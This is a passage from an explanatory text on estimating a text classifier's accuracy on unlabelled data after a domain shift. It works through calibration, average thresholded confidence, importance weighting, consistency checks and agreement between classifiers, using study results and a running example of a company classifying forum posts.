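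The correction divides the probability of each label by its average probability for the random strings. Suppose a tweet gets 0.90 for "hate" and 0.10 for "neutral", and the random strings average 0.95 and 0.05. The corrected scores are 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, for "hate" and 0.10/0.05, or 2, for "neutral", so the label changes to "neutral". On the three tweet tasks, this raised GPT-J's average macro F1 from 50.8 to 64.2 out of 100. The method uses no ground-truth labels, but it relies on the random strings being uninformative. If nearly all the tweets really were hateful, random strings drawn from their vocabulary would contain many hateful words, and the correction would cancel some of the real evidence of hate.

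Newer models have favourite labels as well. Pramanik and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude to label Bengali comments, with instructions to answer "Neutral" if the sentiment was unclear and "No" if they couldn't tell whether a comment was sarcastic. These are some of the counts for the 500 comments that people also labelled:

| | People | ChatGPT | Gemini | Grok | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
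| Neutral | 316 | 446 | 460 | 470 | 173 |
| Negative | 90 | 23 | 29 | 19 | 231 |
| Sarcastic | 35 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 33 |

Grok labeled 94% of the comments neutral, while people labeled 63% neutral. Pramanik and colleagues attribute this to the instructions. That is plausible, but all four models had the same instructions, and Claude labeled far too many comments negative instead. Claude's count of sarcastic comments is close to the human count, but it may not have picked the same comments.

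Models also seem to default to certain answers when a task gets harder. In *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), the model Mixtral had to pick a text's author from a list. As the list grew from 3 names to 15, it concentrated its answers on a few of them, and its accuracy fell from 30% to 3.3%, which is below chance. Condrey won the contest described above by asking two Claude models whether a person or an AI had written each solution. On short solutions that offered little evidence, both tended to answer "AI".

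### Two test sets with almost the same share of fakes

Verma's study of fake-news detection directly compares a classifier that works with one that labels nearly everything the same way. The study uses a popular dataset of 21,417 genuine articles from the news agency Reuters and 23,481 articles from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. Verma removed duplicates, subject labels and the name "Reuters", which appeared in 99.2% of the genuine articles and almost none of the fake ones. He then trained DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, separately for two tests.

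In the first test, DistilBERT was trained on earlier articles and classified later ones. In the second, both the genuine and the fake articles came from different subject sections in training and test. The genuine training articles all came from a politics section, and the genuine test articles all came from world news.

| | Later articles | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| Articles in the test | 7,361 | 11,024 |
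| Truly fake | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| Recall for fakes | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Precision for fakes | 0.986 | 0.149 |
| F1 on held-out training articles | 0.9956 | 0.9995 |
| F1 on the test | 0.992 | 0.259 |

These figures also give the share of articles that DistilBERT labelled fake, which is the share it correctly labelled fake divided by precision:

predicted share = prevalence × recall / precision

- Later articles: 0.113 × 0.9988 / 0.9857 = 0.1145, or about 11.5%
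- New topics: 0.119 × 0.9992 / 0.1489 = 0.799, or about 80%

On the later articles, DistilBERT wrongly labelled about 12 genuine articles as fake. On the new topics, it mislabelled about 7,500 genuine articles, or 77% of them, and its overall accuracy was about 32%. Prevalence and recall hardly differ between the two tests, so the rise in the share of articles predicted to be fake comes almost entirely from the higher false-positive rate. Someone who saw only the output for the new topics could just as well have concluded that four fifths of the articles were fake.

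The usual check, F1 on held-out training articles (validation F1), did not reveal the failure. DistilBERT's validation F1 was higher in the case that failed, at 0.9995, because the validation articles came from the same sections as the training articles. When Verma repeated the new-topics test with five random starting points, validation F1 averaged 0.9999 and test F1 averaged 0.26.

The likely cause is a shortcut made up of many small differences in style. Verma examined this with simpler linear classifiers, which give each word or pair of words a weight. Words such as "said" and the names of weekdays counted towards "genuine", while words such as "video" and "getty", from the photo agency Getty Images, counted towards "fake". These words reflect the habits of a news agency and of websites, and are weak evidence of whether a story is true. Removing the 1,000 words with the largest weights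 only reduced F1 from 0.981 to 0.926, which suggests that the shortcut was spread across many more words. But the new-topics test changed subject, publication section and period of collection together, so we can't tell which of them caused DistilBERT's errors.

### Class mix, threshold or ranking

F1 can fall for several reasons that call for different remedies. Fake articles made up about 60% of the training articles for the new-topics test but only 12% of the test itself, and that difference alone lowers precision and therefore F1. The threshold may also be in the wrong place. Or the classifier may no longer score fake articles higher than genuine ones, in which case changing the threshold won't help.

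Verma separates these with three further measures and compares DistilBERT with the best of the linear classifiers. The first, prior-matched F1, removes the effect of the class mix. Verma discarded genuine articles at random until fakes made up 46.1% of the test set, their share of the whole dataset, then calculated F1 and averaged it over 20 repeats. The second, best-threshold F1, is the highest F1 that any threshold could have given on the original test set. Finding that threshold requires the correct labels, so the measure is useful for diagnosis, but a user could not have chosen the threshold this way at the time.

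Average precision measures how well a classifier ranks fake articles above real ones. With the articles sorted from the highest to the lowest "fake" score, it is the average, over all the fake articles, of the fraction of articles ranked at or above each one that are fake. A perfect ranking gives 1, and a random one gives roughly the prevalence, here 0.119.

| | Linear, later articles | Linear, new topics | DistilBERT, later articles | DistilBERT, new topics |
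|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 as used | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Prior-matched F1 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| Best-threshold F1 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Average precision | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.87 |

The change in class mix explains most of the linear classifier's drop in F1 on new topics. Its F1 is 0.99 on an ordinary random split and 0.81 on new topics, but rises to 0.94 on new topics once the mix is restored. It labelled about 16% of the new-topic articles as fake, not far from the true 12%.

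The class mix explains much less of DistilBERT's failure. With a false-positive rate of 77%, it labelled about 88% of the articles fake even in the rebalanced test. Its threshold was badly placed, since a better one would have raised F1 from 0.26 to 0.80. Its ranking had also deteriorated, though it was still far better than chance. DistilBERT had been slightly better than the linear classifier on a random split, so anyone choosing by that test would have picked the model that failed worse. Verma concludes that the more powerful model relied more heavily on the shortcut, but this conclusion rests on one model and one dataset.

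Average precision tends to fall when fakes become rarer because it is calculated from precision, but Verma treats it as unaffected by the class mix. His main comparison therefore somewhat overstates the loss of ranking ability, since fakes make up 46.1% of the random split and 11.9% of the new topics. The later articles are a fairer baseline because their share of fakes is almost the same as that of the new topics. DistilBERT's average precision is 0.9999 on the later articles and 0.871 on the new topics, so most of the drop reflects a real loss of ranking ability.

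*CrisisFake* (2026) uses a similar distinction to test detectors of AI-written text on short posts about disasters, comparing default thresholds with thresholds set on 6,000 separate texts. The user can keep a classifier if a new threshold fixes the problem, but needs a different one if the classifier ranks documents poorly.

### A failure that looks less uniform

Verma also trained the classifiers on the whole dataset and applied them to LIAR, a set of 1,267 short political statements rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The ROC-AUC of the three classifiers he tried fell to between 0.54 and 0.57. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen fake item gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing gives 0.5. All three were less accurate than labelling every statement genuine, which would have been right 56% of the time.

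Mixed predictions do not show that a classifier works. The best linear classifier from the earlier tests labelled about 66% of the statements fake, when the true share was 44%, yet it had almost no ability to tell the classes apart. DistilBERT still had a good deal of that ability on the new topics.

The LIAR statements differ from the training articles in length as well as source, averaging 18 words against 415. Verma acknowledges that the test can't separate the effects of length and source, and suggests repeating it with full-length articles from another collection. The meaning of "fake" also changed, since it refers to articles from a flagged outlet in the training data and to claims that a fact-checker rated false in LIAR.

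### Near-certain in the wrong direction

Verma reports which labels the classifiers gave but not how confident they were. Shen and colleagues report confidence for a detector of AI-written text that they tested on unfamiliar topics. The detector was RoBERTa, a pretrained language model somewhat older and larger than DistilBERT. The same AI models produced the machine-written texts in training and testing, so only the topic domain was new.

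The detector was near-certain about 99.4% of the texts and right about only 69% of those. Nearly all of its near-certain errors were human-written texts that it called machine-written, and these made up 60.4% of all the human texts. Counting the machine-written texts it identified correctly, it gave a near-certain "machine" label to about 79% of the collection, when the true share was 50%. A user without labels would have seen a large majority in one class and hardly any doubtful cases.

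The detector could still rank texts fairly well, with an average ROC-AUC of 0.934 over the ten domains. Shen and colleagues argue that this figure doesn't show the problem, because a detector in use needs a threshold. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of human texts, the detector caught 59% of machine-written texts on average in the new domains, compared with 80% when the test texts came from the training domains. The results ranged from 27% for one domain to 87% for another, even though the training procedure was the same each time.

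Shen and colleagues partly repaired the detector using ten labelled texts per class from the new domain. They adapted a second version of the detector on these texts, then combined the two versions' scores for each text. This raised the average detection rate at the same 1% limit from 59% to 69%.

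## How well does a classifier's confidence predict its accuracy?

Measuring a classifier's confidence requires no labels, and researchers have devised several ways to estimate accuracy from it. The company can try each one on its forum posts. Suppose its classifier had 95% accuracy and 96% average confidence on the held-out emails, and has 98% average confidence on the posts.

### Average confidence and a simple correction

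The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence, which is 98% for the forum. This estimate is right if the classifier is well calibrated on the posts. It can also be right by luck, if overconfidence on some posts cancels out underconfidence on others.

A method called difference of confidences starts from the accuracy in the source domain and subtracts any fall in confidence. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, define it as:

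estimated accuracy = source accuracy − (average source confidence − average target confidence)

For the forum, this gives 95% − (96% − 98%) = 97%. If average confidence on the posts had been 90%, the estimate would be 89%. The correction works if the classifier is equally overconfident in both domains, because the excess appears in both averages and cancels. It fails if accuracy falls but confidence doesn't.

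### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates accuracy as the share of answers above a confidence threshold instead of averaging the confidence scores. The company's classifier got 50 of 1,000 held-out emails wrong, so the analyst chooses a threshold that exactly 50 of those emails fall below, say 0.71. The analyst then applies the same threshold to the forum. If 9,900 of the 10,000 posts are above 0.71, the estimated accuracy is 99%.

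ATC requires only that the number of emails below the threshold equals the number of errors, and that this remains true in the target domain. The 50 emails below the threshold don't have to be the ones the classifier got wrong. With more than two classes, an analyst can replace confidence with negative entropy, the sum of p log p over the classes, which also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes. With two classes, both scores rank the documents in the same order and give the same estimate.

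Garg and colleagues prove that ATC can estimate accuracy exactly even when a classifier relies on a shortcut that becomes less reliable. In a simplified version of their example, every email contains evidence for its correct class, worth between 0 and 10 points and evenly distributed. The email's tone adds 2 points to whichever class it suggests. The classifier makes a mistake only if the tone is misleading and the evidence is worth less than 2 points. If the tone misleads in 10% of emails, a fifth of those get the wrong label, so the error rate is 2%. ATC then sets its threshold at a 1-point lead for the winning class, because 2% of emails have a smaller lead.

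On a forum where the tone misleads in 60% of posts, the error rate is 12%. The lead is also below 1 point in 12% of posts, so ATC correctly estimates an accuracy of 88%. But if the evidence is weaker too, worth only 0 to 2 points, the classifier mislabels every post with a misleading tone. Only half of those posts have a lead below 1 point, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 70% when the actual accuracy is 40%.

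### Importance weighting

Importance weighting estimates accuracy in the target domain from labelled source documents, giving more weight to those that are more common in the target domain than in the source. Each document x gets the weight p_t(x)/p_s(x), its probability in the target domain divided by its probability in the source domain. The estimate is the weighted share of documents classified correctly.

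Long documents rarely repeat, so in practice an analyst sorts them into groups. The company could use the labels that its classifier assigned:

| | Share of emails | Share of posts | Weight | Accuracy on emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled A | 23% | 95% | 4.13 | 82.6% |
| Labelled B | 77% | 5% | 0.065 | 98.7% |

The estimate is 0.95 × 82.6% + 0.05 × 98.7% = 83.4%. It is lower than the others because the classifier's "complaint" labels were less reliable than its "not a complaint" labels even on emails, and it labeled nearly all posts "complaint". Garg and colleagues group documents by confidence instead. Both versions assume that accuracy within each group stays the same. Neither can account for kinds of document that never occur in the source domain, since there are none to give more weight to.

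Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, show how much depends on the cause of a shift. They used data from a music-streaming service, where a classifier predicts which customers won't renew. In one simulation, they increased the share of inactive customers. In another, they imitated a database fault by setting the activity figures to zero for a random half of the customers. They compared importance weighting with a form of optimal transport, which matches each new record to a labelled old one and assumes that the records have changed but the outcomes haven't. These are the average errors in the estimated F1 score:

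| | Less active customers | Database fault | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume F1 hasn't changed | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Importance weighting | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Optimal transport | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

Each method did well only on the kind of change it assumes. When both changes happened together, the best estimate came from assuming nothing had changed. The classifier's inputs look similar in the first two cases because inactive customers and customers with missing data both have low activity figures.

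### Regression on altered datasets

Deng and Zheng (2021) proposed learning from examples how a shift in the data relates to accuracy. An analyst alters labelled source data in many ways, measures the classifier's accuracy on each version, and fits a line that predicts accuracy from a quantity that can be measured without labels, such as the distance between the original and altered data. For text, the alterations might include adding typos or removing the second half of each document.

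Suppose the company fits a line relating accuracy to average confidence. Its classifier has 95% accuracy at 96% confidence on the original emails, 87% at 92% on emails with some typing errors, and 79% at 88% on emails with many. Accuracy falls by two points for every one-point drop in confidence, so the line predicts 99% accuracy on the forum, where average confidence is 98%. But the relationship found by adding typing errors may not hold when customers write on a public forum instead of by email.

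Garg and colleagues tested this weakness on images from Living-17, a dataset in which each class contains several kinds of living thing. They fitted a line to shifts involving only the kinds seen in training, then tested it on new kinds. The fitted line reduced the average error of the difference-of-confidences method from 24.4 percentage points to 13.3. ATC had an average error of 10.2 points without any fitting.

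### Tests on reviews, comments and images

The main comparison by Garg and colleagues in 2022 included two text collections, Amazon reviews and online comments from CivilComments, which people had rated for toxicity. They trained DistilBERT on the source data, estimated its accuracy on each target set without labels, and checked the estimates against the labels. For images, they used other neural networks and many kinds of shift.

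Temperature scaling divides a classifier's raw scores by a constant T chosen on held-out source data. If one class's raw score is 4 higher than the other's, the confidence is 98% when T is 1 and 88% when T is 2, but the predicted label stays the same. On Amazon reviews, applying temperature scaling before using average confidence to estimate accuracy reduced the error of the estimate from 8.0 points to 2.4.

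The table shows the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after temperature scaling. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and Nonliving-26 groups objects from ImageNet into broad classes.

| | Amazon reviews | CivilComments | ImageNet, natural shifts | Nonliving-26, new kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 2.4 | 11.0 | 6.0 | 29.9 |
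| Difference of confidences | 2.3 | 11.0 | 5.8 | 29.3 |
| Importance weighting | 2.3 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 31.5 |
| ATC, using confidence | 1.6 | 7.1 | 2.2 | 20.1 |

ATC was the most accurate in all four columns, but its error varied from under 2 points to 20. Someone with an unlabelled collection doesn't know which column their data most resembles. New kinds of object within familiar classes caused the largest errors, and a forum might similarly contain kinds of complaint that nobody sends by email.

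Later results show that how well ATC works also depends on the classifier. Deng and colleagues measured how well each score tracked accuracy across altered versions of ImageNet, using R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line can explain. ATC's R² was 0.98 with one network and 0.41 with another. They also used ATC to estimate the accuracy of 45 classifiers that detect tumours in tissue images, and ranked them by their estimated accuracy on a new test set. The rank correlation with the true order was only 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

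Ordinary calibration fits one correction for all classes, so average confidence can match overall accuracy while being too high for one class and too low for another. This matters when predictions are near-uniform. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) fit a separate temperature or ATC threshold for each class and combine several confidence scores, which also lets them estimate recall and F1. On real-world image classification tasks, their method reduced estimation error by 43% compared with earlier methods. For the company, correcting each class separately would lower average confidence for "complaint" labels to 83% on emails, but the analyst would still have to assume that the same correction works for the forum.

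*Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin. It trains a second model on labelled source data to predict whether each of the classifier's answers is correct, using signals such as confidence and entropy. A statistical test then compares the second model's average prediction in the two domains. The null hypothesis is that accuracy has fallen by more than the margin, so a classifier passes only if there is enough evidence against this. Pouget and colleagues ran the method on land-use images and on CivilComments. On the land-use images, it detected every accuracy drop of more than 3 percentage points.

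Without assumptions about the shift, nobody can ensure that the second model is calibrated on the target data. Suppose it predicts an average accuracy of 95% on the emails and 97% on the forum posts because the company's classifier is more confident on the posts. The classifier would then pass a test with a 3-point margin, even if it had mislabelled most of the posts.

Li and Deng and their colleagues tested their methods on images, so their rankings may not hold for text. The comparison on Amazon reviews and CivilComments is more relevant to the company, but it covers only one language model and two kinds of writing.

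### Measuring how predictions spread over classes

A classifier that puts nearly everything in one class can have high average confidence, so some methods also check how evenly its predictions spread over the classes. The simplest, class entropy, averages the predicted probabilities over all documents and measures how evenly the result divides among the classes. With two classes and near-certain predictions, an even split gives 1 bit, the company's emails (23% labelled A) give 0.78 bits, and the forum (95% labelled A) gives 0.29 bits.

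The nuclear norm reflects both how confident the predictions are and how evenly they are spread among the classes. It is the sum of the singular values of a table of predicted probabilities, with one row per document and one column per class. The singular values measure how much the table varies in each independent direction. Deng and colleagues scale the sum so that its maximum is 1, which it reaches when predictions are certain and evenly divided among the classes. If every prediction is certain, the emails score 0.96 and the forum 0.85, and the forum would score 0.71 if every post were labelled A. Converting these scores into accuracies requires a line fitted to labelled datasets.

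In Deng and colleagues' image tests, the average R² was 0.86 for average confidence, 0.91 for class entropy and 0.98 for the nuclear norm. Most of these tests had about the same number of images in each class, so a classifier that assigned most images to a few classes had to make many errors.

When Deng and colleagues made some classes much rarer than others, class entropy no longer tracked accuracy well, but average confidence and difference of confidences still tracked it. The nuclear norm became less reliable when the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many images as the most common one. The company's emails fall below that threshold, with one complaint for every four other messages. On a collection of wildlife photographs with very uneven classes, class entropy had a rank correlation of −0.42 with performance, so classifiers with more evenly spread predictions tended to do worse.

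Another method, confidence optimal transport (COT), estimates error directly from spread. It measures how much predicted probability must move between classes to match a reference set of labels. As *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* explains, average confidence does the same but uses the classifier's own labels as the reference, so it can underestimate error. COT uses the source labels instead and assumes that the class mix is about the same in the target domain.

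The company's accuracy estimate depends heavily on the choice of reference. COT estimates about 26%, because about three quarters of the posts would have to move from A to B to match the 20% share of complaints in the emails. Average confidence gives 98% for the same predictions. COT's estimate would be close if complaints were still 20% of the posts, but far too low if nearly all posts were complaints.

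*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to monitor radar detectors. It shows that average confidence tends to overestimate accuracy when the predicted class mix differs from the true one, and it uses the class mix of the training data as the reference instead. This makes sense where the mix of targets and background is fairly stable. Deng and colleagues suggest adapting the reference if the class mix in the target domain is known or can be estimated, but the company doesn't know the mix on the forum.

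### When almost every score is near 1

Average confidence can't reveal much about errors if a classifier is nearly certain about everything. In Shen and colleagues' test on unfamiliar topics, the detector of machine-written text had a confidence of at least 0.95 on 99.4% of the texts. Confidence can't fall below 0.5 with two classes, so the average must have been at least:

0.994 × 0.95 + 0.006 × 0.5 = 0.947

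Only about 69% of the answers were right, so average confidence would overestimate accuracy by at least 25 points.

Difference of confidences would hardly help. Average confidence in the source domain can't exceed 100%, so it can't have fallen by more than 5.3 points in the new domain, and the estimate can't be more than 5.3 points below source accuracy. Shen and colleagues report an average recall of 89.2% over the two classes for a detector of the same type, trained and tested on all ten topic domains. From that starting figure, the method would estimate an accuracy of at least 83.9%.

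ATC can still respond because it depends on the order of the scores, but its threshold may lie among scores that are almost identical. *Softmax is not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)* (2026) explains why they bunch together. When the leading class's raw score rises by a small amount, its confidence c rises by about c(1 − c) times that amount. Raising the raw score by 0.1 therefore adds about 0.001 to a confidence of 0.99, but only about 0.0001 to a confidence of 0.999.

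Suppose a two-class classifier is 95% accurate on emails, and the leads of its winning class follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 1.9. ATC needs 5% of emails below its threshold, which puts it at a lead of about 6.9, or a confidence of 0.999. Small changes in the average lead on a forum then have large effects on the estimate:

| Average lead on the forum | Average confidence | ATC estimate |
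|---|---|---|
| 9 | 99.92% | 87% |
| 10 | 99.97% | 95% |
| 11 | 99.99% | 98.5% |

The top label's lead over the runner-up might grow only because forum posts are longer. ATC would then give a higher accuracy estimate whether or not the predicted labels were right. If the software had rounded confidence to two decimal places, nearly all the scores would be 1.00, and ATC would have no usable threshold. An analyst can avoid the rounding by using raw scores, but still has to assume that a given lead corresponds to the same accuracy in both domains.

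### Calibration in a new domain

Ovadia and colleagues showed in 2019 that calibration gets worse when the data shift, even where a classifier keeps some of its accuracy. This makes all of these methods harder to trust in a new domain. Researchers usually measure calibration with expected calibration error (ECE). They group answers by confidence, find the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences, giving larger groups more weight.

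Suppose a classifier gives 600 answers at 95% confidence, of which 80% are right, and 400 answers at 60% confidence, of which 65% are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. Its average confidence is 81% and its accuracy is 74%, a gap of 0.07. This gap can never be larger than the ECE, and here it is smaller because the classifier is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second, so the errors partly cancel.

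*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tests how well a confidence correction fitted on ordinary text works on the same text in capital letters. The model, Laya, picks answers from a fixed list. Capitalising the text reduced its accuracy from 68% to 50% and raised its calibration error from 0.170 to 0.260. The old correction lowered the error to 0.169, while a new one fitted on the capitalised text lowered it to 0.116, so the old correction gave 63% of the improvement that the new one did. For a fine-tuned version of Laya, it gave only 38%, lowering the error from 0.202 to 0.160, compared with 0.091 for a new correction. Capital letters don't change what a text means, so a move to a new kind of document could be harder to correct for.

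Confidence may also become less useful for identifying wrong answers. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tests models that find names, such as company names, in financial text. The table shows how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, measured by ROC-AUC, where random guessing gives 0.5.

| Source of confidence | Original domain | News | Tweets |
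|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned encoder, a model in the same family as RoBERTa | 0.922 | 0.633 | 0.615 |
| Language model, probability of its whole output | 0.839 | 0.661 | 0.626 |
| Language model, probability of the names only | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.721 |

The confidence score that worked best in the original domain was the worst in both new ones. If the company chooses a score by its results on source data, it could therefore pick the one that fails most on the forum. The study also asked the language model the same question repeatedly and used the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. This measure was better calibrated overall, but in both new domains accuracy dropped among the answers with the highest agreement.

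*Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (2026) finds a similar pattern when language models answer questions. A separate model trained to predict which answers will be correct learns which kinds of question are easy, but what it learns doesn't transfer to new questions. The average log-probability of the words in the answer needs no such training and predicted correctness on new questions much better.

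### Confidence from prompted language models

Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared several ways to measure a language model's confidence when it classifies text from a prompt. They tested eleven open models on five tasks, including sorting customer requests and checking facts. They asked some models to state their confidence, sampled repeated answers, and calculated confidence from the probabilities the models gave to each label's words.

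The method hardly affected accuracy, which averaged about 72% for most methods that used the full label names. Word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an average ROC-AUC of about 0.76, compared with 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and repeated sampling. But they weren't well calibrated. A standard version had an average ECE of 0.22, compared with 0.15 when models chose from five phrases ranging from "not at all confident" to "completely confident".

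Higher accuracy didn't guarantee better calibration. Gemma 4 31B reached 80% accuracy with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.19 in one configuration that used word probabilities, while the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B reached 75% with an ECE of 0.05. Average confidence would therefore predict Qwen's accuracy better than Gemma's. Cook and Song measured performance on each task but didn't test a move from one kind of document to another, so these results don't show what happens in a new domain.

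The way software extracts a label can make a prompted model look more certain than it is. If the software allows only the words "toxic" and "safe", it discards the probability of every other word and rescales these two to total 100%. Suppose a model gives 4% to "toxic", 0.2% to "safe" and the remainder to words such as "rude" and "borderline". Rescaling raises "toxic" to 95%. *The Silent Vote* (2026) examined CivilComments texts on which people disagreed, with toxicity ratings between 0.3 and 0.7. Standard restricted decoding gave probabilities above 0.90 for these texts. Adding up the probabilities of words with similar meanings brought the scores closer to the human ratings.

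Calibrating on the majority label can hide disagreement among annotators. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to the full range of human answers. The temperatures fitted to the full range were 2.2 to 3.5 times higher for judgements about whether one sentence implies another, but only about 1.3 times higher for images. Calibrating on majority labels therefore left the models much too confident about the sentences.

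Labelled examples can greatly improve calibration. *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (2026) reports that fitting a single temperature on 400 items reduced the ECE of Jev, a commercial text classifier, from 0.206 to 0.048. The company could fit a temperature for the forum too, but only after people had labelled some of the posts.

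## Does agreement between classifiers show that they are right?

Consistency is another kind of evidence available without labels. The company might find that its classifier gives nearly all 10,000 forum posts the same label, keeps its answer when someone rewords a post, or agrees with a second classifier.

Consistency across documents is weaker evidence than consistency across rewordings or agreement between classifiers. It shows that the posts share something the classifier responds to, which could be that they are complaints or just that they are blunt. Consistency across rewordings shows that an answer doesn't depend on the exact words, and agreement between classifiers shows that it doesn't depend on the peculiarities of one model. But all the classifiers can still make the same mistake on every rewording. Inconsistency is more conclusive, because if two answers about the same post differ,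 at least one is wrong.

### Rewordings and repeated runs

Suppose someone rewords every post without changing whether it is a complaint, and the classifier's label changes for 10% of them. The classifier must be wrong about one version of each of those posts, so its average error rate over the two versions is at least 5%. If no labels change, the minimum error rate is zero, which adds nothing to what the company already knew. A classifier that relies on blunt tone to identify complaints will make the same error on every rewording that is still blunt. Polite rewordings would reveal the problem, but someone has to suspect that tone affects the labels before thinking to try them.

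Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use contradictions in a similar way. They show a language model two opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and we can tell this without knowing which claim is true. If two models both accept both claims, they share an error. But the check can't distinguish a model that accepts only the false claim from one that accepts only the true claim. In their example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. They both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, so the check finds those 6 shared errors and misses the other 4.

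The company could ask a prompted model whether each post is a complaint and, separately, whether it is something other than a complaint. A model that mistakes bluntness for complaining would answer "yes" and then "no" for a blunt post that isn't a complaint, so its answers would be consistent but wrong.

Running an ordinary trained classifier repeatedly is uninformative because it returns the same label every time. A prompted language model generates its words partly at random, so its answers can vary. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from models that had answered each question 50 times. On graduate-level multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of runs in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was that consistent in 62% of cases, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Agreement between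 runs predicted correctness in every comparison, but weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59.

A model can give the same wrong answer every time it is sampled. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Larger models made fewer other errors, but these repeated errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common. A standard detector that measures variation among samples had a ROC-AUC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied, but 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated errors (guessing gives 0.5).

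A consistency measure can predict accuracy well if someone has already used labels to relate the two. In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) compare a model's direct answer to a complex question with the answer it reaches in steps. For "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", the steps would include finding out when the war ended and who was president then. They tested twelve models on four question-answering datasets. To predict one model's accuracy, they fitted a line relating consistency to accuracy for the other eleven on the same dataset. The predictions were off by 3.0 percentage points on average.

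The method needs no labels for the model whose accuracy it predicts, but it needs the other models' true accuracy on the same questions, so the company would have to label forum posts to fit such a line. Deciding whether a post is a complaint also has no obvious series of steps to compare with the direct answer.

### Error rates from three classifiers

Several classifiers can reveal their own error rates if their mistakes are unrelated. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2014), show how to calculate them for a task with two classes. Two classifiers agree on a document when both are right or both are wrong. If their error rates are e₁ and e₂, and their errors are independent, the share of documents on which they agree is:

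a₁₂ = (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) + e₁e₂

This rearranges to 2a₁₂ − 1 = (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂). Two classifiers give one equation with two unknowns, but three classifiers give three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include classifier 1, and dividing by the equation for the remaining pair, gives:

(1 − 2e₁)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

For example, if the three classifiers agree pairwise on 74%, 66% and 62% of documents, the solution is error rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

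The equation always has a second solution, because a positive number has two square roots. Suppose all three pairs agree on 82% of documents. Then (1 − 2e)² is 0.64, so 1 − 2e is either 0.8 or −0.8, and the three classifiers all have an error rate of 10% or all have an error rate of 90%. Platanios and colleagues point out that replacing every error rate e with 1 − e leaves the agreement rates unchanged, so they also assume that every classifier does better than chance. That assumption is reasonable on familiar data, but the company is trying to find out whether it holds on the forum.

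Platanios and colleagues tested the method on classifiers that decide whether a noun phrase belongs to a category such as "river" or "beverage". Each classifier used different evidence: the adjectives that occur with the phrase, its spelling, the phrases around it, or the verbs that occur with it. When they used three of these classifiers and assumed that errors were independent, the estimated error rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average, and some estimates were impossible or worse than chance.

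The errors were far from independent, although the designers had tried to make them so. The rate at which two classifiers made the same mistake differed from the rate expected under independence by about eight times that expected rate, on average. Platanios and colleagues then stopped assuming strict independence, used all four classifiers, and chose the solution that fitted the agreement rates with the least dependence between errors. This reduced the average error of the estimates to 0.5 points.

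### When every classifier chooses the same class

Suppose that three classifiers label every forum post a complaint. Each pair agrees on 100% of the posts, so the equations give an error rate of either 0% or 100%, and assuming that the classifiers beat chance rules out 100%. If only 20% of the posts are complaints, the true error rate is 80%. All three classifiers are wrong about the same 8,000 posts, whereas two classifiers with this error rate and independent errors would both be wrong about only 6,400. Looking for the solution with the least dependence doesn't help, because an error rate of zero fits the agreement rates without any dependence.

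The estimate is just as misleading when the predictions are only nearly uniform. Two classifiers that each label 95% of the posts A must agree on at least 90% of them, because they can only disagree where one of them labels the post B. If three programs ignored the text and each independently labeled a random 95% of the posts A, any two would agree on about 90.5% of the posts, and the equations would give each program an error rate of 5%. If A is the label for complaints and 20% of the posts were complaints, the true error rate would be 77%.

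Disagreement would be more informative. The share of documents on which two classifiers disagree can't exceed the sum of their error rates. If a second classifier labelled only 30% of the posts as complaints, the two would disagree on at least 65% of the posts, so their error rates would average at least 32.5%. The company would know that at least one classifier was performing badly, but not which one.

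### Retrained copies

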